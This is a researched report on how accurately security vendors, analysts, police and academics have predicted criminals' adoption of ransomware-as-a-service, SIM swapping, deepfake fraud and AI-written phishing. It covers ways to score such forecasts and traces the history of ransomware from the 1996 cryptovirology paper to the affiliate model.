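# How accurate security experts have been in predicting when criminals adopt new technology

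## The four crimes and the people who predict them

Security companies, analyst firms, police agencies and academic researchers regularly predict that criminals will soon take up some new technology. Readers of these predictions, such as banks, then have to decide whether to pay for a new defence now or wait, which costs nothing until the crime arrives. If a bank acts now and the crime takes another ten years to arrive, it will have spent money every year for very little benefit.

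The warnings often come from knowledgeable people. On 11 November 2026 Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, told a conference in Dublin that during 2027 AI would transform ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports that he expects more gangs, faster break-ins and new forms of extortion. McArdle studies these gangs for a living, and his employer sells protection against them. A listener could not tell from either fact how often people in his position turn out to be right, or by how many years they tend to miss.

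Checking the experts' accuracy means comparing their old warnings with what criminals did afterwards. Four crimes have enough written evidence for this comparison: ransomware-as-a-service, SIM swapping, deepfake fraud and AI-written phishing. The sample is small, and it isn't random because all four are real crimes today. Studying them therefore cannot show how many confident warnings were about crimes that never happened.

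### How the four crimes make money

In ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply file-locking malware to other criminals for a fee or a share of the ransoms. These customers, known as affiliates, break into a company's network, copy its data, lock its files and demand payment. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026), the people who run the service may also negotiate with victims, launder the money and host a website for publishing stolen files. Qilin, a dominant brand in 2025, lets its affiliates keep 80–85% of each ransom. The business depends on three fairly ordinary technologies: encryption that the victim cannot undo, hidden websites for recruiting affiliates, and cryptocurrency for moving ransoms across borders without a bank.

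SIM swapping means getting a phone company to move a victim's number to a criminal's SIM card, the chip that ties a phone to a number. The criminal calls the company posing as a customer who has lost a phone, or bribes an employee. The victim's calls and texts then go to the criminal, including the login codes that banks, email services and cryptocurrency exchanges send by text message. The criminal uses those codes to reset passwords and empty accounts. This takes no special equipment, but it became worth the trouble only once enough companies treated a phone number as proof of identity. Some groups also use SIM swapping to get into companies. Europol lists it among the methods of LAPSUS$, a gang that broke into several large technology firms.

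A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to imitate a real person. Criminals mostly use deepfakes for old kinds of fraud. A finance clerk gets a call in the boss's voice asking for an urgent transfer, or a parent hears what sounds like their child begging for money. According to Fox 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI lists voice clones and fake videos, social media profiles and identity documents among the things scammers make with AI. To make a deepfake, a criminal needs samples of a person's face or voice, which many people have already posted online, and a model that can learn from them.

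Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get someone to type a password into a fake page, open an infected file or pay a false invoice. In AI-written phishing, a language model has produced some or all of the text. The sender still makes money by using the passwords, selling them or collecting the payment directly, but writing the messages takes less time and money. A gang working in a foreign language used to need a translator or had to accept mistakes, and tailoring a message to one person could take an afternoon. Europol reports that generative AI now lets gangs outside the EU personalise their stories for EU citizens very quickly. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money, and Europol says AI makes this fraud more realistic. The FBI puts reported losses from it at $3 billion for 2025, whether or not AI was involved.

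The four crimes overlap. Ransomware gangs often use phishing to get into a network. In 2023, members of Scattered Spider, a group that Europol links to SIM swapping, claimed to have gained access to British and American companies for a ransomware operation.

This makes counting difficult. The best-known public tally comes from IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which publishes yearly counts of complaints and reported losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, 3,611 of ransomware and 971 of SIM swapping. It also records 22,364 "AI related" complaints, but the FBI adds this label to complaints of other types. The label covers both deepfakes and AI-written messages, and some of the same complaints are presumably also counted as business email compromise. All of these figures include only complaints that victims chose to send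 to one American agency, and nobody knows how many victims sent none.

### Who makes the predictions

Most published predictions come from vendors, the companies that sell security products, and most vendors publish at the end of the year. Google publishes a forecast every November (Greenberg, 2025, *Preparing for Threats to Come*), and it released its analysis for 2027 on 11 November (Google, 2026). There are so many of these lists that people rank them. In one ranking, Security Boulevard's *The Top 26 Security Predictions for 2026 Part 2* (2025), most of the entries contain six to ten predictions or more. Vendors write these lists for their customers, the people who run companies and the people who defend their networks.

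Security vendors usually put a year on their lists of predictions but don't give each prediction its own deadline. *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) summarises TrendAI's new list. One item does have a deadline. TrendAI predicts that by the end of 2027, criminal markets will price a hacked system according to the access to AI that comes with it. Most of the other items describe things that will happen "increasingly" or "more often", and no item in the summary has a probability. *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) gives seven trends from the security company Kaspersky, also without probabilities. One is that attacks by AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, will become "commonplace". To check this in December 2027, a reader would have to decide how many attacks count as commonplace.

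Vendors do not really claim to see the future. Greenberg wrote that Google's forecast contains no "crystal ball" predictions and builds on trends its staff can already observe. Kaspersky's Vladislav Tushkanov said that exact predictions even a year ahead have become nearly impossible. This caution is honest, but it makes many of the predictions very hard to get wrong. For example, TrendAI's researchers predict that criminals will increasingly hand whole break-ins over to AI systems, and add that this is already happening. Only a reversal of the trend could prove them wrong. To its credit, TrendAI also reviews how its main projections for 2026 turned out, though it chooses the criteria itself.

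*Security Predictions 2016* (Schatz, 2016) is ten years old but has the largest count of such predictions in this report, with 238 from 41 sources for a single year. After removing general remarks about the industry, such as the prediction that companies would hire more security chiefs, Schatz had 187 about threats. He found that few if any of the forecasters followed a rigid process, and thought they tended to follow trends and overrate whatever was in the news. He still wanted security staff to use the lists, as a kind of wisdom of the crowd. He cited research which found that combining eight to twelve experts works well if they know different things and have different biases. That condition is hard to meet for companies that sell similar products and read each other's lists. A surge in AI-driven scams and more automated ransomware were among the common themes GovTech found in vendors'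 reports for 2026, but agreement among thirty vendors may be much weaker evidence than agreement among thirty independent experts.

Analyst firms such as Gartner and Forrester sell research and advice to companies that buy technology. Their predictions tend to be more specific. Forrester (2025) predicted that companies would put off a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027, giving a quantity and a year but, again, no probability. Gartner's *Top Cybersecurity Predictions for 2027 and Beyond* (2026), which announces a conference session on 7 December, offers the audience advice on how to tell whether a prediction will come true, as few vendors do. But analysts write mostly about what companies will buy and how they will organise themselves, and less about criminals. Outsiders also see only part of the work, since the full text of Forrester's *Predictions 2026* on cybersecurity is available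 only to clients.

Police agencies write for officials and other police. Europol, the EU's police agency, has regularly published a threat assessment on internet crime since 2011. It relies mainly on intelligence from investigations that Europol supported, which for the 2026 edition were cases from 2025. This gives Europol evidence about offenders from seized servers and arrests, which most vendors lack. Most of the assessment covers the past year. A short final chapter looks ahead, but in vague terms. Fraud networks "are expected to" keep using AI, and attacks that knock websites offline "will likely" continue. Europol gives no dates and doesn't define "likely" as a percentage. Intelligence agencies, which write for governments, use similar language, but some publish a key that matches each phrase to a range of percentages.

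In academic workshops, by contrast, the organisers invite a few dozen people from universities, police forces, government and business, and give them a list of possible crimes. Small groups sort the crimes on several scales, such as how much harm each would do, how much it would earn, how feasible it is and how hard it would be to stop. The ranking is published in a journal article for other researchers and policymakers. It can cover as long as fifteen years, but it doesn't give a date or probability for individual crimes. A crime can score high on harm even when every participant doubts that it will happen soon, because the organisers may ask people to judge harm as though the crime had already succeeded, which is a sensible way to keep the scales separate.

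The percentages in surveys of practitioners are shares of respondents who hold an opinion, but readers easily mistake them for probabilities. In a Kaspersky study that Gibson cited, 74% of companies acknowledged the security risks of AI but believed that responsible behaviour by staff could greatly reduce them. Only 7% thought the risks were systemic and beyond the reach of staff training. Even if 74% of security managers expected a deepfake attack next year, the chance of an attack on any one of them could still be 2%. Vendors pay for many of these surveys and use them in their publicity, and the questions tend to be about worry and readiness rather than events that anyone could later check.

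### Can, will, and how much

Someone who predicts that "criminals will soon use deepfakes" may mean that deepfakes can be used for crime, that criminals will use them, or that they will cause large harm by some date. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, but forecasters constantly switch between them, often within one paragraph.

Feasibility is the easiest to establish. One working demonstration is enough, whether by a researcher or a thief. SIM swapping did not need one, because phone companies move numbers to new SIM cards every day for customers who have lost their phones.

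Whether criminals adopt a new technology depends on their alternatives. A gang that can already get into networks with stolen passwords has little reason to learn a more sophisticated method, even one that works well in a laboratory. A single recorded crime shows that someone tried a method, but it takes repeated cases, or evidence that criminals are buying the tool, to show that the method has caught on.

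We can't tell from adoption alone whether a technology has increased the harm criminals do. Suppose a gang that used to write its phishing emails by hand now has a language model write them. Its victims may lose exactly what they would have lost anyway, while the gang only saves time. Or the gang may send fifty times as many emails and multiply the losses.

Since a technique cannot cause harm unless criminals use it, and they cannot use it unless it works, the chances multiply:

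P(large harm by a date) = P(feasible) × P(adopted, if feasible) × P(large harm, if adopted)

where every term refers to the same date. Take some invented numbers. Someone is 95% sure that a technique will work, thinks there is a 70% chance that criminals will then take it up in time, and gives 40% to large losses if they do. The chance of large losses by the date is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 27%. A forecaster could quite sincerely call the technique a near certainty, with feasibility in mind, while a listener hears a near certainty of heavy losses.

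McArdle's talk made claims about feasibility, adoption and harm. His claim about feasibility is that AI frameworks such as Artex let attackers find and exploit weaknesses rapidly. Gibson mentions good evidence for this, an FBI report from November 2026 of a case in which an attacker using Artex got from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The case also shows that at least one attacker has used the tool. On adoption and its effects on the criminal market, McArdle forecast that the number of ransomware groups will grow and that the brokers who now sell access to networks will have to find something else to sell. His claim about harm is that attacks will become more profitable, and the three-hour break-in is very little evidence for that. He gave a year, 2027, but Coker reports no figure for losses or for the number of groups.

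Police agencies blur the same distinctions. In its chapter on fraud, Europol calls AI that plans and acts by itself a "developing driver" of crime and adds that its adoption will raise the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels". In the closing chapter, Europol says criminals have already begun using systems that can run entire criminal operations with little or no human involvement. These statements can all be true, but a police chief would probably picture a crime wave in progress after reading only the last one, and think there was still time after reading only the first.

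Part of the trouble is that no forecaster has good information about all three: whether an attack works, whether criminals have adopted it, and how much victims lose. A vendor's researchers can test whether an attack works, often before any criminal has tried it. Police learn about adoption from the cases they investigate, which takes months or years. Figures on losses come later still, and only once somebody decides to collect them. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025, published in April 2026.

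## How to score a prediction about crime

A warning can be checked only after police, victims or researchers have recorded what criminals did. The scorer then follows six steps: collect the forecasts, reword each one so that it can be proved wrong, decide which milestone it refers to, date that milestone, calculate the error in years, and look for crimes that nobody predicted. Every step involves a judgement that can change the score, so it is safest to write down the choices before looking at what happened.

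### Collecting forecasts and making them checkable

The forecasts have to come from documents written at the time. People remember the warnings that came true, and a forecaster who summarises an old prediction may leave out the qualifications.

Schatz's study of the predictions for 2016 shows how to collect predictions before anyone can know which will come true. It was published by ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage computer systems. Between October 2015 and January 2016, Schatz gathered 238 predictions using search alerts, press releases, notices from vendors and sources he knew from earlier years. He didn't claim to have found every prediction.

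He then sorted the 187 predictions about threats by hand into 15 categories, which he had used since 2013. Many predictions covered several subjects, so he often had to settle for a subjective "best fit". He checked this sorting with two automatic analyses of the wording. One drew a network of words that tend to appear in the same predictions. The other was a topic model, a statistical method that treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that often occur together. The model worked best with 17 topics, close to his own 15. He found by both hand and machine that the main worries were the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices connected to the internet, and malware, including ransomware. The software also picked out health care and insurance against breaches. Vendors wrote more about connected devices, politically motivated hackers and new regulation than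 in the two previous years, and less about mobile phones.

Schatz mapped what vendors were worried about but did not check what came true. The result of such a check can depend on how the scorer classifies an event. In October 2016, as Forrester noted later that year, attackers used hacked household devices against Dyn, a company that helped web browsers find websites. Most of Schatz's sources had warned about connected devices, but only IBM had said much about denial of service, which means flooding a target with traffic until it stops working. The Dyn attack involved both, so most of the industry would get credit for predicting it if the scorer classified it under connected devices, but only IBM would if it were classified under denial of service.

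The scorer then restates each prediction as a claim that could prove false, with a named act, a deadline and, where possible, a quantity. The heading and text of a prediction often don't match. Kaspersky's *Advanced threat predictions for 2025* covers sophisticated hacking groups, many of which work for governments. One forecast is headed "Increasing supply chain attacks on open-source projects", meaning attacks that plant malicious code in free software that other programs rely on. The text below it says that the number of attacks may not rise, but that the number discovered definitely will. The scorer has to pick one of these claims, and the one about the number of attacks is nearly impossible to check because nobody can count undiscovered attacks.

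Some predictions cannot be restated in a form that can be checked. Rapid7's *2025 Cybersecurity Predictions* (2025) included the line that security teams "should prepare for both the predictable and the unpredictable", which is advice and cannot turn out false. Other predictions are specific but describe something the public might never see. The insurer Resilience predicted that a Fortune 500 company would fall victim to a deepfake attack in 2025. Resilience's chief data officer, Ann Irvine, admits in *How our 2025 cybersecurity predictions held up* that a company of that size wouldn't necessarily have to report a $1 million transfer. A checkable version would be that a company, court or police force will publicly confirm such an attack by the end of 2025. This is slightly unfair to the forecaster, because a successful attack that stayed secret would count as a miss.

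### Choosing a milestone and dating it

A new crime passes several milestones, often years apart, and a warning may be about any of them. Three are useful for scoring:

- **First recorded use** is the date of the earliest documented crime that used the technology. It can move backwards when somebody finds an older case.
- **Routine use** begins when independent sources report the technology in recurring crimes, or on sale to criminals with evidence that buyers use it. An advertisement alone isn't enough, because criminals also sell each other things that don't work.
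- **Large-scale loss** begins in the first year in which reported or traced losses from the technique pass $50 million.

The $50 million threshold is arbitrary, and a small change to it can affect which years count. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* puts losses from SIM swapping in 2023 at $48.8 million, so that year falls just short but would count if the threshold were $45 million.

The evidence for the date should come from somebody other than the forecaster. Resilience predicted that ransomware would become more lucrative in 2025, then used its own customers' insurance claims to conclude that it had. There were fewer claims, but the incidents cost more. Other sources produced different results. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record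 levels*. That is about 1% more than its first count for 2024, $813 million, but 8% less than its revised count of $892 million, which includes payments it later linked to gangs. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to grow to about $900 million in the same way, which would be 1% above the revised 2024 figure. The losses that victims reported to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, rose by about 160%.

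Comparing figures of the same age from the same source is safest, and here that shows almost no change. Resilience could still be right about its own customers.

### What IC3 counts and what it leaves out

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has some advantages as a source for scoring predictions. It has collected complaints since 2000, it sells no security products, and its analysts review complaints as needed and try to avoid counting the same loss twice. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI also publishes a short leaflet listing the ten costliest types of crime in that total, which include neither ransomware nor SIM swapping.

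IC3's figure for ransomware in 2025, $32.3 million, is about one twenty-fifth of what Chainalysis traced. Part of the gap arises because Chainalysis follows payments to criminals, while IC3 adds up the losses victims report. But the FBI itself calls its ransomware total "artificially low". The total normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. Some organisations report an attack without giving a loss, and the total omits attacks reported directly to FBI field offices.

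The totals also vary widely from year to year. Ransomware losses reported to IC3 went from $59.6 million in 2023 to $12.5 million in 2024 and then $32.3 million in 2025, while the number of complaints rose steadily, from 2,825 to 3,156 to 3,611. A few large victims can probably move the whole total by reporting a loss or leaving the field blank. These swings can decide whether a forecaster is judged right. *2024 trends* (Gregory, 2024), a review published by IBM, considered a forecast that 2024 would bring a "recession" in ransomware and concluded that the question was still open. IC3's figures for that year support either verdict, since losses fell by 79% and complaints rose by 12%.

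IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type. If a criminal takes over a victim's phone number and then empties a cryptocurrency account, IC3 may count the case as SIM swapping or as another crime type, but not both. The reported losses for a crime type may therefore be too low even when every victim complains.

The AI label also depends on what victims notice and choose to mention, because IC3 applies it when the information in a complaint refers to AI. A person who gets a call in a daughter's cloned voice may work out later what happened, but someone who pays a false invoice after reading a well-written email has no way of telling whether a language model wrote it. In 2025 only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise carried the label. The true share involving AI could be many times higher.

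The FBI believes that many victims don't notice when scammers use AI, and points out that scams with a reported AI element accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams. This is weak evidence, because the AI share would also be small if most of the scammers had not used AI. The reports can also overcount AI use, since a fake investment scheme that promises profits from an "AI trading system" would presumably be counted even if the criminals had written everything themselves.

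IC3 first used the label for 2025, so there are no earlier figures to compare. Losses that year were $893 million, far above the $50 million threshold, so they may well have crossed it before then. 2025 is therefore only the latest possible date for large-scale loss, and a scorer who treats it as the actual date will make old warnings look more premature than they were.

### Working out the error in years

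The timing error is the observed date minus the predicted date, so a positive number means the prediction was too early. In an invented example, a security company warns in December 2017 that criminals will use drones to break into office wireless networks in 2018, and that businesses face a major new threat. In August 2018, police find a drone carrying equipment for stealing passwords on a bank's roof. By 2020, police in two countries are reporting such cases every few months. In 2022, yearly losses first pass $50 million.

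| Milestone | Predicted | Observed | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded use | 2018 | 2018 | 0 |
| Routine use | 2018 | 2020 | +2 |
| Large-scale loss | 2018 | 2022 | +4 |

The company predicted the year of the crime correctly, but a customer who bought anti-drone equipment in 2018 paid for it four years before the heavy losses began. The company never said that it was predicting losses, but the phrase "a major new threat" suggests that it was, so it is probably fairer to score the prediction as four years early.

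If losses had still not passed $50 million by the end of 2025, the error would be at least eight years, with no upper limit because losses might never pass that amount. Leaving such cases out of an average because they have no exact number would make the group's timing look much more accurate than it is, since these are the forecasters' worst misses.

Repeated warnings are also hard to score. Suppose the company issues the same warning every December, each time for the following year. The edition for 2022 has no error on losses, the one for 2018 is four years early, and the average over all five editions is two years. A scorer who finds only the last edition will think the company has perfect timing. Averages can also hide errors. A forecast four years early and another four years late average to zero, so the scorer should also report the average size of the errors, ignoring whether each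 forecast was early or late.

To find the crimes that nobody warned about, a scorer has to start from a list of costly crimes, such as the FBI's ten, rather than from a list of warnings, and search for warnings published before each crime took off. Suppose forecasters issued 20 warnings and six came true. If those six crimes were among ten costly ones that appeared in the same period, then 30% of the warnings were right and the forecasters foresaw 60% of the crimes. A company could raise the second figure by warning about everything, but that would lower the first. The search for warnings is never complete, because some forecasts go only to paying clients and others may use an old name for the crime.

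### Forecasts with probabilities

If a forecaster gives a probability, a finer test is available. The Brier score takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, squares it, and averages the result over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A 90% forecast that comes true scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one that fails scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who gives each of ten crimes a 90% chance averages 0.33 if six of them happen. Someone who knows nothing about crime could score 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

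Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If events given 90% happen only 60% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If three of ten feared crimes occur, a forecaster who gave each one a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but a bank still doesn't know which three to prepare for. That forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A forecaster who gave 80% to those three and 10% to the other seven would score about 0.02.

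Measuring calibration also takes a lot of forecasts. If someone correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 90% chance, all ten will happen only about a third of the time. A perfect record on ten forecasts, let alone four, is therefore weak evidence about whether 90% was the right number.

Most published predictions about crime cannot get a Brier score because they contain no probability. Kaspersky predicted that in 2025 "we will most likely see" sophisticated groups targeting popular open-source AI models by adding malicious code or biases. In *Advanced threat predictions for 2026*, Kucherin (2026) reviewed the company's 2025 predictions and marked this one as not fulfilled. It scores 0.36 if "most likely" meant 60% and 0.81 if it meant 90%, and only Kaspersky could say which it meant. Treating every plain "will" as 100% is no better, because each miss would get the worst possible score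 of 1, and forecasters could fairly object that they never claimed certainty. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking for a probability on every question. The timing error requires only that a forecast name a year, so it can be used for many more of the warnings that vendors and analysts publish.

### How forecasters grade themselves

Some forecasters voluntarily grade their own past predictions. Forrester has one of the better scales because it separates predictions that were too early from those that were wrong. In Forrester's *Reflections On 2020*, an A means "We were right and we have proof", a B means the evidence is almost conclusive, and a C means there is some evidence but not enough. A D means the prediction was too early, and an F means the event didn't happen. Forrester gave its five predictions for 2020 a B, an A, a B, a C and a D, with the D going to a forecast about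 losses from deepfakes.

The A is hard to justify. Forrester had predicted that a local government would seek disaster relief for ransomware damage. As proof, it cited state governments that had budgeted to help private businesses with security incidents, and three states that had trained police and National Guard members to do the same. None of these is a local government asking for disaster relief. The D has a different weakness, because at the end of 2020 a prediction that was too early looked exactly like one that would never come true. Giving a D rather than an F therefore meant predicting that the event would still happen.

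Forrester had been just as generous in 2016. It said its predictions were detailed enough for events to prove them wrong, and gave itself A, B, A-, B- and A. One prediction was that two chief executives would step down because of a breach. Forrester gave itself a B for this after the chair of the Democratic National Committee and the prime minister of Iceland resigned. It conceded that neither was a chief executive, and a strict marker would have given the prediction an F. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*, which covers the whole firm's predictions, gives no letter grades and discusses four hits and two misses. These are only some of the year's predictions, so a reader can't work out a success rate.

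Kaspersky grades every forecast on its list about advanced threats. For 2024 it judged six of nine fulfilled, one partly fulfilled and two not. For 2025 Kucherin counted seven of eight as fulfilled. One of the seven was headed as a forecast that sophisticated hacking groups would use deepfakes, and its text said they would clone voices and impersonate key people. The evidence in the review is a single campaign against South Korean targets, in which the attackers used AI to forge military identity documents. That satisfies the heading, but it does not show that the groups were cloning voices. To its credit, Kaspersky marked the forecast about AI models as a failure, although it could have cited attacks on the software around them as fulfilment.

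Resilience counted four of its six forecasts for 2025 as correct, one as wrong, and one (a deepfake attack on a Fortune 500 company) as having "sort of happened". Two of the four correct forecasts were fairly safe. One was that public awareness of cyber risk would continue to increase, and the other was that hostile states would not cause a nationwide internet outage. The base rate of such outages, meaning how often they happen, is very low. Almost anyone could have made the second forecast and been right, so it is weak evidence of Resilience's skill.

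Other reviews are even looser. The security company Bugcrowd predicted for 2025 that "In 10 years, we'll likely look back on this season as a defining period", and marked this as validated after one year. Rapid7 gave no grades and listed no misses. Its evidence for its prediction that "greater visibility" would be a life preserver for security teams included its own account of how its service helped one customer and a forecast of the market's size in 2030.

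## Ransomware-as-a-service: predicted and observed dates

Ransomware has the longest record of forecasts among the four crimes, starting with a 1996 paper by two cryptographers. Most later forecasters correctly expected more ransomware. They said less about the affiliate model that made the crime so large, and even less about gangs stealing a victim's files before locking them.

### A working design in 1996

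Extortion by software predates the forecasts. In 1989 a program that offered information about the risk of AIDS encrypted the user's hard drive after 90 restarts, then demanded a licence fee for the key. Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, counted it among the first attempts at extortion with malicious software. They also described the One-Half virus, which encrypted the hard drive but carried the key in its own code, so anyone who analysed the virus could find the key and repair the damage.

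Public-key cryptography removes this weakness. It relies on a pair of keys, a public one that locks data and a private one that unlocks it, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Young and Yung showed how an attacker could use such a pair:

1. The attacker puts the public key in the virus and keeps the private key.
2. On each computer, the virus generates a random session key, K, encrypts the files with it and overwrites the originals.
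3. The virus encrypts K with the public key and shows the victim the result, along with the attacker's phone number.
4. The victim sends the encrypted K and a ransom. The attacker decrypts K with the private key and sends it back.

Every victim needs a different K, so a victim who pays cannot rescue the others. Young and Yung also proved that the attack depends on the victim having limited computing power. Without that limit, the victim could recover anything the attacker could, but with real computers only the holder of the private key can undo the damage, unless the victim has a backup.

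Young and Yung showed that the technique could work by building a test version for the Macintosh, which took up less than 7 kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds. Their paper is harder to use as a forecast, because they didn't say when criminals would adopt the idea. In the attacks they describe, one person writes the virus, collects the ransom and returns the key, with no affiliates.

### Waiting for a way to collect the money

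A criminal who copied the 1996 design would still have needed a safe way to receive the ransom. In *Predictions 2013*, a list he presented for the security company Symantec in late 2012, Kopelke wrote that criminals had tried ransomware before but "there was never a good way to collect the money". He thought online payment had solved this, so he expected extortion to become harsher and more destructive in 2013.

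In 2012 a program called Reveton was locking screens in many countries with a fake police notice, which told users to pay a "fine" with a prepaid voucher code, the usual payment method at the time. Reveton's developers worked with other criminals who spread it, and Britain's National Crime Agency later called it the first ransomware-as-a-service business. But Reveton typically locked the screen and not the files, so anyone scoring predictions who counts only file-locking malware would have to use a later date.

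Vouchers work for ransoms of a few hundred dollars but not a million. In late 2013 a large spam campaign spread CryptoLocker, which encrypted files and accepted Bitcoin. McAfee Labs (2016), the research arm of a security vendor, called it the first ransomware to use the currency, and wrote that Bitcoin "opened the door to anonymous ransom payments". Bitcoin payments are less anonymous than this suggests, because anyone can follow them on a public ledger, which is how Chainalysis counts ransoms. Bitcoin's more lasting advantage is that no bank can block a very large transfer. The service can also pay its affiliates in Bitcoin.

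Criminals took a while to settle on Bitcoin. In September 2014, Europol's *The Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (iOCTA) 2014* (2014) named WebMoney, a centralised payment service, as a common choice and described cryptocurrencies as still evolving. A year later, *The Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2015* (2015) reported that Bitcoin was becoming the common currency of cybercriminals in the EU.

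CryptoLocker appeared 17 years after Young and Yung's paper. Nobody could have worked out that interval in 1996 by studying the malware, because Bitcoin did not exist until 2009. But Reveton's operators collected payments without cryptocurrency, so Bitcoin probably explains the size of later ransoms better than it explains the start of the ransomware business.

### How developers and affiliates divide the work

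The developer writes the malware, updates it to evade antivirus software, and runs the website where victims pay. An affiliate can break into a network or buy access from a broker who is already inside. The affiliate then looks for files worth copying and for the backups that would let the company refuse to pay. After the malware runs, a note on the screen directs the victim to the developer's site.

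The 1996 key scheme also protects the developer's income. If the developer holds the private key, an affiliate can't sell a victim the decryption key without going through the service.

The developer's share of a ransom varies. Tox, a kit that McAfee's researchers found in May 2015, was free to use, and its developer took 20% of each ransom. The developers of Cerber, which appeared in early 2016, took about 40%. By 2025 Qilin was keeping only 15–20%, perhaps because skilled affiliates, who carry out the attacks, could choose among many services. On a $400,000 ransom, Qilin would keep $60,000 to $80,000 and the affiliate would get the rest. The service earns well by having many affiliates at once.

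Chainalysis found, in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, that jumps in payments to brokers who sell access to networks typically come about 30 days before increases in ransom payments and leaked victim data. This gives defenders about a month's warning, far less than vendors promise in their annual lists, but it is based on money that criminals have already spent.

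Much of this division of labour existed before ransomware relied on it. In 2014 Europol described criminals who rented out hacked computers, tested malware against antivirus products, laundered money or charged a fee for every machine they infected. One rental service, the Blackhole exploit kit, gave subscribers free updates and used flaws in people's software to install whatever its customers wanted, including ransomware. A forecaster who knew this market could have reasoned that ransomware would soon be sold the same way, and at least one did.

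### The lists for 2013 and 2014

McAfee Labs' *2013 Threats Predictions*, published in late December 2012, comes closest to forecasting the business model. It gave a "good chance" that "ransomware kits will take the lead from malware kits" in 2013. Its opening summary predicted kits for mobile phones that would let criminals without programming skills extort payments. McAfee's researchers had noticed that kits accounted for much of the malware on Windows and expected the same to happen with ransomware.

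McAfee's forecast deserves less credit for two reasons. McAfee reported in the same paragraph that the first ransomware kits were already on sale, so it was predicting growth. A kit is also simpler than an affiliate scheme, because the seller can take the money and disappear, whereas a developer who earns a share of the ransoms has to keep the service running. McAfee still predicted the most important feature, that people who couldn't write ransomware would be able to use it.

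Symantec predicted more and nastier ransomware for 2013. Kopelke expected "more professional ransom screens" and methods that made it harder to recover a computer, and CryptoLocker did both before the end of that year. Firstpost's *Ransomware Will Be The Premiere Cybercrime Strategy In 2013* (2012) presented the prediction as a broader one, that ransomware would lead all cybercrime, and that took longer. In 2014 Europol still described malware that steals bank logins as the "cyber workhorse" of the criminal underground. By 2015 almost all the police forces it consulted ranked ransomware among the main threats.

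Ransomware was not new when these lists came out. The writer who covered Symantec's list for BetaNews (2012) had already removed ransomware from his own computer that year.

Both McAfee lists from this period emphasized phones. The announcement of the 2013 list (McAfee, 2012) called ransomware that locks a phone or tablet a prominent trend for the coming year, and McAfee (2013) expected it to "proliferate on mobile devices" in 2014. According to Europol, the first mobile ransomware appeared in 2013, and a version that encrypted a phone's files followed in June 2014. That September, Europol described the encrypting kind as still in limited circulation but thought wider spread was inevitable. The technical forecast was correct, but the large ransoms of later years came from company networks. A bank that spent its money on protecting staff phones because of these lists would have prepared for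 the wrong attack.

In September 2014, Europol predicted that criminals would develop file-encrypting ransomware further and build encryption into other malware. At the time, about 65% of European police forces had encountered some form of ransomware, mostly fake police notices like Reveton's, and Europol did not yet count the file-encrypting kind as a significant threat in their casework. In the 2015 edition of its report, Europol wrote that attacks had grown in scale and impact "as projected". This is another case of a forecaster judging its own prediction, but the evidence came from police forces across the EU. The prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong, although its main fault is that it gave no date.

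Europol also acknowledged that police often notice a threat well after the security industry does. If a scorer dates routine use from police reports, vendors' predictions will seem to have come further in advance than they did.

### The forecast that ransomware would subside

In November 2016, McAfee Labs wrote that individual criminals wanted a share of ransomware profits and either signed up as affiliates or built on public code. This is good evidence that ransomware-as-a-service was well established by then.

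The same document contains the most famous wrong forecast about ransomware. Under the heading "Ransomware subsides in the second half of 2017", Christiaan Beek predicted that attacks would fall in volume and effectiveness by the end of that year. He cited new anti-ransomware products, more arrests of the people behind the attacks, and No More Ransom, a project in which police and companies give victims free tools for unlocking files. Beek thought the experienced gangs would carry on and the many small imitators would give up.

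This forecast was better than most of the vendors' lists. It gave a deadline, a direction and reasons that others could dispute, and it went against the commercial interest of a company that sells protection. Liska (2017), in *7 Ransomware Trends to Watch for in 2017*, disputed it within two months. He argued that criminals would keep using ransomware for as long as it made money, and he expected it to change from a quick, opportunistic crime by people with few skills into an ordinary hacking tool.

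For a while, Beek's prediction seemed right. Ransomware complaints to IC3 fell from 2,673 in 2016 to 1,783 in 2017 and 1,493 in 2018. IC3 misses most ransomware losses, but the complaints moved in the direction he predicted. WannaCry and NotPetya caused enormous damage in May and June 2017, but he still expected trouble in that half of the year, and neither outbreak depended on affiliates.

In 2018 several vendors suggested that covert cryptocurrency mining was replacing ransomware. Mining malware uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency, so the criminal doesn't have to persuade anyone to pay. Kaspersky drew this conclusion in June 2018, reporting that the number of its users who encountered ransomware had fallen by almost 30% in a year, while the number who encountered mining malware had risen by about 44%.

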